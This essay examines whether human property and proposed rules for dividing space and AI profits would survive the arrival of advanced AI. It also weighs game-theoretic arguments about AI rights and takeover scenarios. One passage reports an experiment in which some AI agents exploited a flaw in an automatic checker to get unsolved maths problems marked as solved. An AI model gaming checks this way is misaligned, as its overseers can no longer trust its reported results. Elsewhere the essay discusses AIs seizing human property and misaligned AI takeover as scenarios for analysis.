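The blogger Scott Alexander agrees that nobody would keep anything if AI were misaligned, but thinks existing property could survive if it isn't. AI companies already publish specifications of how their models should behave, and he expects these to keep requiring AI to serve its users and obey national law. An executive who wanted to seize power would have to change the specification without safety staff, shareholders or the government stopping them. There may also be too little time between AI that works like a good remote employee and superintelligence for anyone to set up a new political order, in which case the existing order would continue, including money.

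AI does not yet follow written rules reliably, and a rule that few AIs are willing to break can still fail if nobody enforces it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 AI agents 71 mathematical problems and forbade them to cheat. They had solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and within 27 minutes agents had exploited it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Only 14 agents cheated, while 24 refused and protested, but the protesters could not remove false proofs or punish anyone.

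Alexander's critics also argue from history that the people who control AI might displace today's shareholders, as barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians and industrialists overtook the landed aristocracy. Alexander answers that anyone taking over would need allies in business and government, and that these allies would be rich people who want money to keep its value. This seems right about the allies' own money, but they could protect that and still dispossess everyone else.

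Owners can also be overtaken without losing their property. Many British aristocrats kept their estates while industrialists overtook them in wealth and power. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, investors become trillionaires but still rank below the few people who control the AIs.

### Trade as a reason for peace

AIs might respect human property out of self-interest. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* models humans and AIs as two players. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

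| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

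Both sides still have to trust each other, because anyone who expects an attack does better by attacking too. Let V be the total that each side would get from trading peacefully. Peace is the better bet only if the chance that the other side will also choose it is above

1,000/(V − 4,000).

This is 99.9% when V is 5,001 and 17% when V is 10,000. Trade must therefore be worth much more than an attack for a little suspicion to be harmless. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would itself reduce suspicion by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

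The model also assumes that a player who attacks late ends up with the same total as one who attacks immediately, as if the gains from earlier trades disappeared. If players keep those gains, peace lasts only if the trade still to come is always worth more than 5,000. Suppose there is a chance q in each round that trade ends for good, perhaps because AIs no longer need anything from people. Future trade is then worth 3/q on average, which is above 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if an AI could win a war while losing almost nothing, or once people have nothing to offer, though they think comparative advantage could postpone that second situation for a long time.

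Peace also would not necessarily preserve anyone's share of resources. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so it should accept any settlement that offers more. But if the AIs had a 99% chance of winning, they would expect about 79% from fighting. A peaceful settlement could then leave people with about 1% to 21%, even if they had owned nearly everything before.

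### Whose property AIs would protect

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to show that AIs would respect human property even if they didn't need human labour. He asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and take Alaska's wealth, which is worth about $1 trillion. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop investing. He argues that AIs with savings would have the same reason not to rob people, even people who only collected rent. He cites Soviet Russia, where industrial output collapsed after the government seized factories and crops, although a civil war was also under way.

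In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer Daniel Filan asks why AIs wouldn't take from those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that every AI may become obsolete one day and will want its savings to be safe if it does. Weaker AIs that still did useful work might also strike, or demand higher pay, if they saw humans being robbed.

This reply assumes that AI keeps improving. Filan suggests that improvement might eventually stop, and Assadi answers that fashions and ways of organising companies would still change. Such changes seem a weak basis for ownership lasting millions of years. MacAskill's argument that owners could defend their star systems indefinitely works best in a civilisation that has already invented everything. AIs in such a civilisation would have little reason to fear becoming obsolete, so human owners might be safe from invaders but not from the AIs running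 their own systems.

AIs could also adopt property rights that protect only AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from his hens. AIs might likewise not distrust an AI for taking from humans. If AIs could inspect one another's minds, they wouldn't need to judge each other's honesty by how they treated humans.

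Assadi doubts that mind inspection would work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also expects AIs to join the economy gradually, working in companies alongside people, so the world would not obviously divide into AIs against humans. Nor does a better-organised group necessarily rob a less organised one. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob him.

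Georgia took land from the Cherokees and distributed it by lottery, and white winners were selling parcels within days. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees made later wars worse, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises. But it did not stop white Georgians from trusting one another's titles. A rule that excludes one group can apparently last if everyone can see who belongs to that group, and it may be easy to tell a human from an AI.

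Assadi's argument also fails if a single AI pulls far ahead of the rest, because that AI would have nobody to reassure. He puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at only 5% to 10%, since improving AI has so far also required more chips and data. His argument carries less weight for anyone who thinks such an explosion is much more likely. At the other extreme, he told Filan that his proposal would be pointless if people could guarantee aligned AI for ever. It is insurance for the cases in between, where many AIs gradually become powerful and people can't entirely trust them.

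### Losing property lawfully

If AI obeys the law, as Alexander hopes, it will also carry out changes to the law. A government could leave all property titles in place but tax every holding at 1% a year and share the proceeds equally. If all holdings otherwise grew at the same rate, this would halve the gap between a large holding and the average in about 70 years.

Americans do not yet seem eager for a universal basic income or public ownership of assets. Clark reports a poll of about 56,000 Americans on 79 policies for dealing with AI's effects on the economy. Expanding apprenticeships had net support of +66, while a universal basic income scored −33 and a national fund that would own assets for the public scored −51. Respondents did support progressive taxes to pay for training. Opinion could change quickly if many more people lost their jobs, though by then the owners of AI might have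 more influence over policy.

Humans could also lose their share of wealth through ordinary investment. *Dos Capital* argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, because they will earn the best returns. If AIs started with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half of everything after 46 years. Humans would still legally own their property and might be very rich by today's standards, but they would control a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

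Governments could slow this by taxing AIs. But Salib and Goldstein warn that very heavy taxes would make AIs' property rights meaningless and so remove the AIs' reason to keep the peace. Giving AIs enough property to make them loyal to the system may therefore conflict with humans keeping most property.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

If people keep control of AI, they could use it to make property more secure than it has ever been. Many copies of an AI could interpret a constitution and check each other for errors. Rival states could also build an AI together to enforce a treaty. Assadi points out that one side might hide a back door in it, and that a less advanced state might be unable to check for one.

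Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce three rules: respect property rights, do nothing that could destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. The AI's role resembles that of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people, property and contracts.

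The enforcer has to travel with the probe because the distances are so large. News of a theft in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth. According to Forethought, empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. Sending enforcers later would be risky, since a rogue settlement might outrun or defeat them.

Each nightwatchman would stay strong enough to defeat anyone in its star system. It would monitor computers and large factories and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Owners in different galaxies could ask it to enforce their contracts, which would allow trades that distance would otherwise make too risky.

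Forethought calls its own proposal "a lock-in event". The code could end moral progress if it were too broad and too hard to change, but people would find ways around it if it were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought thinks the plan may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent a catastrophe, but would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

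Even under a narrow code, an AI that protects property would have to start from some list of owners, so it would protect a bad division at launch as much as a good one. The other rules would need interpreting too. *AI 2040 Plan A* acknowledges in its plan for space that it might take advanced AI to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

Forethought would let voters everywhere amend the code. But as the universe expands, distant settlements will stop receiving messages from the centre, so later amendments would not reach them. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies were too far apart to harm one another. Property titles within each galaxy would then depend again on whoever held power there.

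The plan would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought worries that a flaw shared by identical nightwatchmen could affect every colony, while using several designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, enforcement has a 1% chance of failing everywhere. With ten, it has almost a 10% chance of failing somewhere and practically no chance of failing everywhere. Ten designs would protect property better, because most owners would keep what they had, but a single design would be safer if one failure anywhere could destroy the universe.

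### When early titles would matter

The value of an early title depends on who has power after the transition:

| What happens | Early titles |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | Void |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Valid only if the group chooses to honour them |
| Many AIs share power and respect human property | Valid, but probably a shrinking share of the total |
| Elected governments stay in control | Valid, subject to taxes and new laws |
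| AI enforces a permanent code that protects property | Potentially valid for as long as the code lasts |

If a small group seizes power, the early division of resources could still matter a great deal, but through physical control of chips and AI models rather than legal ownership. For example, a company that rents chips might be better placed than the shareholders of the company that owns them.

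The value of better allocation rules is proportional to the chance that property titles survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people stay in control and titles survive, and that only those futures have any value. A rule that made those futures 5% better would then be worth as much as raising the chance from 10% to 10.5%. If the chance were 50%, the same rule would be worth five times as much. At 10%, work on keeping control of AI probably deserves priority, but a better rule could still be worth having if it took little effort to write. Some rules might also raise the chance itself, for example by making it harder for any group to gather enough chips to seize power with AI.

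## Proposed allocation rules and whether they avoid lock-in

If property titles survive the arrival of advanced AI, the rule that created them will affect how much of the future they lock in. To compare the proposals, it helps to ask whether later people can revise the division, whether the division creates owners who could block a revision, and whether it settles only who decides about a resource or also what they may do with it.

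A few limits on how resources are used, such as the nightwatchmen's bans on mass suffering and on anything that could destroy the universe, could keep more futures possible than leaving use completely open.

### Seizing, buying and inheriting space

If nobody agrees on a rule for allocating space, Forethought thinks the result is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", or first possession. People could later change the allocation only by defeating or persuading the owners, who would be those who had claimed space faster than everyone else.

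An auction would sell galaxies instead of leaving them to the race to claim them. People treated the first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies as a joke, according to Fin Moorhouse's essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026), and auctioning galaxies may sound absurd too. But the first American frequency auction raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions.

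Suppose 10 billion galaxies are within reach and everyone bids everything they own. The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so a galaxy would cost about $50,000 and a person of average wealth could buy one. But the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of all wealth, so they would get a twentieth of a galaxy each. The richest 1% own almost 40% and would get nearly 50 each. Nobody would spend everything, but the shares would be the same if everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth.

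An auction of permanent titles to galaxies gives people a reason to revise the division but no lawful way to do so. If the galaxies sold for very little, a later government might declare the sale unfair and cancel it.

Equal shares would at least be a fairer starting point. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann take up a 1986 proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler. On a chosen "Inheritance Day", every living person would receive an equal, permanent and saleable share of all unclaimed resources in space. Like Trammell and Patel, Peterson and colleagues expect income to come mainly from capital once AI surpasses human skills, so they want everyone to own some. Dividing what nobody owns should also meet less opposition than taking property from its current owners.

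The division would happen only once, so that nobody could get a larger share by having more children. Parents would provide for their descendants from their own shares.

Since hardly anyone has managed such an asset, Peterson and colleagues would hand over part of each share immediately and keep most of it in trust, as rich parents do for a young heir. They also point to Poland, where 27 million people received stakes in competing investment funds that managed newly privatised companies. Both are sensible ways to protect people from selling their shares too cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers.

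However, a trust still fixes the division on the first day. Everything has an owner from then on, and the trust only delays when each owner gains control. Someone born a week after Inheritance Day would get nothing except by gift or purchase, no matter how slowly the trust paid out.

An equal share is also hard to define, because people value different places differently. Two people can solve this by having one divide the resources and the other choose a share, but Peterson and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to do this for all of space. It is also unclear who should get a share. Forethought asks whether future generations and digital people should, but leaves the question open.

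### Saleable claims and the *Plan A* dispute

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026) describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040. It covers space in an epilogue and a separate supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team took this material out of the main text because it feared that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

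The plan would distribute claims on space widely and let people sell them. Slavery and torture would be illegal everywhere. People who were already rich could trade assets on Earth for more claims, so some people would end up with far more galaxies than others, though everyone would still be very rich by today's standards. The supplement discusses a waiting period before sales, and the epilogue describes setting aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

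One critic objected that saleable claims would make the distribution of wealth when AGI arrives permanent. On this view, the gap would matter much more than a gap in luxuries does now, because energy can keep a mind running, and someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. People who expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives also have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand, and to oppose safety measures that would delay their reward. A prize for altruism might mainly reward people who are good at seeming altruistic.

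One could reply that few people would sell, because claims on the reachable universe would be worth far more than all the money on Earth. But whether people would sell depends on what they know and how badly they need money. If half of humanity, about four billion people, would sell their shares for $10,000 each, buying those shares would cost $40 trillion, about a fifth of what the richest 1% own. The critic's worry therefore seems reasonable.

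The critic's first alternative is an inalienable share, which its holder could not sell, pledge as collateral or lease out on a thousand-year term. These restrictions would stop a few buyers from collecting everyone's claims. They have precedents, such as the American rule that people cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits.

A ban on transferring claims would also stop trades that benefit both sides, such as swapping distant galaxies for nearby ones. Some holders might be unable to make good use of claims they could not sell, as happened on Native American reservations. Letting people trade claims only for other claims might solve part of the problem, though it would be hard to tell a fair swap from a disguised sale.

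An inalienable share is itself a kind of lock-in, because it fixes an equal division and gives billions of holders a reason to resist any revision that would leave them with less. That lock-in may well be worth accepting, but the share doesn't provide for people born later.

A ban on sales might also lead people to trade political influence instead. Forethought suggests they could promise to use their influence on one another's behalf. Buying votes is illegal in most democracies, but swapping them is effectively legal in the United States. A milder rule would cap what people can commit in early deals at, say, 10% of their eventual claim, so someone who made a terrible bargain would still keep the other 90%.

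Existing law gives some protection. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist. So a speculator who paid people today for any space claims a future government might give them could have trouble enforcing the deal.

### Releasing space in stages

The other option is to leave most of space unassigned. The supplement to *Plan A* raises the idea of distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. After the second round, 80% would still have no owner, so people could correct mistakes from the first two rounds without taking anything back.

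The intervals could not keep growing at that rate. If each release took ten times as long as the one before, the tenth would come after ten billion years, when most of the galaxies now within reach would no longer be reachable.

Ten percent is also a very large first portion. The critic of *Plan A* would at first allocate only the region within 1,000 light-years, then release further shells of the same thickness one at a time. That region contains roughly ten million stars, or about one in every 200 trillion within reach. If eight billion people shared the light of those stars equally, each person would have billions of times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. A tiny first release could therefore satisfy nearly every want people have now.

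Later rounds need a rule about who counts as a person. Suppose the second release gives an equal share to everyone alive a century from now. If someone had made so many digital copies of himself that he and they were half the population, together they would collect half of the release. The organisers could count him and his copies as one person, but they might find it harder to decide how to count children designed to agree with their parent.

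The greatest difficulty is stopping early holders from taking the rest. Suppose ten groups hold all of the first two releases, or 2% of the total each. If they divided the remaining 80% among themselves, each would have 10%. Suppose also that a failed attempt would cost a group 99% of what it has. A group that values each doubling of its resources equally would try only if its chance of success, p, satisfied

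p × ln 5 > (1 − p) × ln 100,

which requires p to be above 74%. A group with linear preferences would try if its chance were above about 20%.

The groups might not have to break any rule. They could vote to cancel the later releases or, if those releases went to the highest bidder, buy them with what they had earned from the first. They could also bribe the people in charge, as land companies did in Georgia.

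The ten groups' incentive to seize the remaining 80% depends on who would otherwise receive it. They would gain only time if all of it was coming to them anyway, but they would gain everything they could take if it was meant for people who had received little. Early holders would therefore resist later rounds most strongly when those rounds would do most to correct the first division. Spreading the first release among billions of people would help, because most of them would lose out if a few groups cancelled the rest.

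### An early deal between two powers

Governments might divide future resources among themselves before anyone agrees on a rule for allocating them to individuals. Forethought argues that the United States and China should reach an agreement early, while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate.

In Moorhouse's example, each country has 10 units of resources now. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000. He assumes that both governments have logarithmic utility, so that they care about the order of magnitude of what they control. To a country with a chance p of winning, the gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed

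10,000ᵖ × 1¹⁻ᵖ units.

At even odds this is the square root of 10,000, or 100 units. The deal offers each side fifty times as much.

The room for agreement shrinks as the odds become less even:

| Chance that the US wins | Value of the gamble to the US | Value of the gamble to China | US shares that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 1% to 99% |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 10% to 99.9% |
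| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 40% to 99.97% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 91% to 99.99% |

Both sides would accept an even split until one side's chance of winning passes about 92%. After that, the stronger side would rather risk losing than split evenly, though it would still accept a larger share. Moorhouse therefore argues for acting early, just as people have to buy fire insurance before a fire starts.

The argument depends heavily on the shape of the utility function. A government with linear preferences would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would have no reason to accept 5,000 instead. The two sides must also roughly agree about the odds. If both were 95% confident of winning, each would demand at least 63% of the total, and no division could satisfy both.

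Moorhouse also thinks the deal would be good from an impartial point of view, because it would avoid the dangers of a single ruler. But splitting everything evenly between the United States and China would leave the other four-fifths or so of the world's people with no claim of their own. In *Plan A*, according to Astral Codex Ten, other countries join the agreement on AI in exchange for a share of the benefits, but have little real say in it.

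Enforcement is harder still, because no stronger power could make the United States or China keep its word. Sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter a country that was about to control nearly everything.

Forethought suggests that the two could grow in step, so that no single breach would be decisive and each could respond to small breaches before they became large. Cold War treaties are a partial precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons, so that both sides stayed vulnerable and neither could safely attack. During an intelligence explosion, though, the two would have to grow at almost exactly the same rate. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows 150% a year and a Chinese one that grows 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after a decade.

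Each country might instead give AI systems the power to punish its own government for breaking the deal. The other country would need to verify that those systems worked, which might be as difficult as verifying the original promise. Or the two could build a joint AI-controlled force that was stronger than either country. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

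The history of arms control gives some reason for caution about whether an agreement to divide galaxies would hold, since it would have to last much longer than arms treaties have. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran began to break down within a few years.

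A temporary deal would be easier to revise. Moorhouse considers an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. But whoever was stronger when the deal expired could demand better terms, so both sides might race for power beforehand. The insurance that justified the deal would also end when the deal expired.

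One reason to wait is that people might give away future resources before they understand what they could do with them, and once labour earns almost nothing, they could not work to recover what they lost. Moorhouse suggests that parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model cancel their deal if it was unwise given what they knew when they signed. This might work between two people under a court, but between two great powers it would depend on the one that had gained more accepting the model's decision.

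A smaller promise could give most of the benefit while deciding much less. Suppose the two governments agree only that the loser will keep at least 10% of the total. Each then faces an even gamble between 9,000 and 1,000 units, which is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000, or thirty times as much as the gamble without a deal. On the logarithmic scale, this captures 87% of the gain from an even split. The agreement leaves 80% of the resources undecided. The winner would still need to keep its word, but it would give up less by doing so than under an even split. An agreement on minimum shares therefore seems a better first aim than a complete division.

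### Sharing the wealth from AI

Companies may earn enormous profits from AI long before anyone reaches another star. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The threshold could be 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Few companies expect to earn that much, so signing would cost them little at the time.

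The clause would share income but leave control with the shareholders. A company could also spend most of its earnings on research and expansion, and so report modest profits while its power grew. A company that made the promise when profits were unlikely would expect to pay little, but keeping it would become expensive once profits arrived.

OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. In 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, with any excess to go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company. The nonprofit may benefit from this, since it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. But the people who would have benefited from extreme profits under the caps had no vote on the change.

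In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership of AGI development among shareholders from many countries. One or more companies would develop AGI under stronger corporate governance and a framework of government rules. The model relies on familiar institutions, and people could invest without waiting for a world treaty. It also aims to reduce the risk that governments will expropriate the companies. Lowering that risk would reassure foreign investors, but it would make an unfair distribution of shares harder to correct later.

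A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objects that the plan would legitimise giving founders and early investors extra ownership of the universe. The commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion. By the time of the comment, the company was planning to raise money at $170 billion. A dollar invested at the later valuation would buy 1/170 of the stake it would have bought at the earlier one, and billions of people have no money to invest. Opening a company to investors worldwide after its value has risen so far does little to change who owns most of it.

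A public fund could give shares to people who cannot buy them. In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. At that rate, about half of a company would pass to the public in under thirty years. Altman would also stop people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, so they could not sign away their share of a growing economy.

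Elected governments can easily revise such a fund, which helps avoid lock-in but makes the payments less reliable. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut the payment roughly in half, and politicians have argued over its size ever since. A national fund that owned half of every large company would also give great power to whoever cast its shareholder votes. Passing those votes on to citizens along with the dividends would reduce this danger.

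Other proposals would distribute computing power. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share to use, sell or donate. The citizens' dividend in *Plan A* rises with compute production, and Astral Codex Ten reports that it grows from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A right to a fixed percentage of all existing compute, updated as the total changes, would keep its value much longer than a gift of chips.

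### Rules that expire

People could also put an end date on any rule they adopt. In a proposal for Forethought, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, especially where we don't yet know enough to decide well. He includes the use of space resources among these cases.

He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years. If people stopped dying, his reasoning would give laws no expiry date.

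Madison replied that most property rights would lapse along with the laws that supported them. He expected violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old distribution and people who wanted a new one, and he thought property would lose value as the expiry date approached. These are serious objections to letting every title expire at once. Staggering the dates would help, since only a small part of property would be in dispute in any one year.

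Twenty years may also be too long if AI makes society change much faster. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. For example, a law could last for as much computation as the world's computers would do in 20 years at today's rate. If that rate doubled every year, the law would expire in just under four years.

The default if nobody agrees on a renewal matters as much as the expiry date. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force, which favoured the United States. If an expired claim returned to a common pool instead, its holder would be the one who needed a new agreement. Even then, renewal might be almost automatic. American radio licences last for a fixed number of years, but the FCC normally renews them, and buyers pay for them on the assumption that it will.

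The proposals give these answers to the three questions:

| Rule | Can later people revise it? | Who could block a revision? | Does it limit use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | Only by force or persuasion | Whoever seized most | No |
| Auction of permanent titles | Only by buying back or cancelling titles | The richest bidders | Only if the terms of sale do |
| Equal saleable claims, with or without a trust | Only by buying back or cancelling titles | Whoever bought up the claims | No |
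| *Plan A*'s saleable claims | Mainly through any later releases | Large buyers | Yes, it bans slavery and torture |
| Equal inalienable shares | With great difficulty | Billions of small holders | It bans sales |
| Release in stages | Yes, for the unassigned part | Early holders, especially if they are few | Each round could set limits |
| US–China split | Only if both agree | Either government | No |
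| Windfall Clause | Yes, by law or a new contract | The company and its shareholders | No |
| Open global investment | Partly, through law and shareholder votes | Founders and large shareholders | Through government rules |
| Public fund | Yes, through elections | Whoever controls the fund | No |
| Titles that expire | Yes, at each renewal | Holders who can secure renewal | Each renewal could set limits |

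### Enforcing a delay

Postponing all claims seems the safest way to keep the division of space open. Forethought lists several ways to do it, including bans on owning certain resources and a requirement for international approval before anyone uses them. These restrictions could take effect only when needed, for example once an intelligence explosion had started or the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept delayed restrictions more readily than an immediate ban, because most of them think the restrictions would not take effect for decades.

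But someone would have to enforce a delay, just as they would a title. 80,000 Hours warns that holding back activity in space may require agreements between countries that are not feasible. A ban that only some countries obey could also let the others take space for themselves. As an alternative, 80,000 Hours considers allocating property in advance. An owner has a particular reason to object when someone takes a galaxy, whereas if nobody owns it yet, everyone loses a little and may leave it to others to respond.

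The great advantage of enforcing a delay, rather than titles after settlement begins, is that the enforcer has to watch only one solar system as long as nobody has left. Enforcing titles would mean placing an AI in every system that people reach.

A rule against claiming other stars becomes harder to enforce as people control more energy. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes at 80% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in a year and a half. Nobody could gather that much in secret today, but someone who controlled the Sun's entire output could supply it in a few millionths of a second. The rule would therefore be much easier to enforce if it came with limits on how much of the Sun's energy any one group could capture.

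MacAskill suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Verified scientific missions could be exempt. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now because no one is planning to do anything it would restrict. Once governments realise that large-scale settlement is coming, he expects them to have perhaps a few years before it begins.
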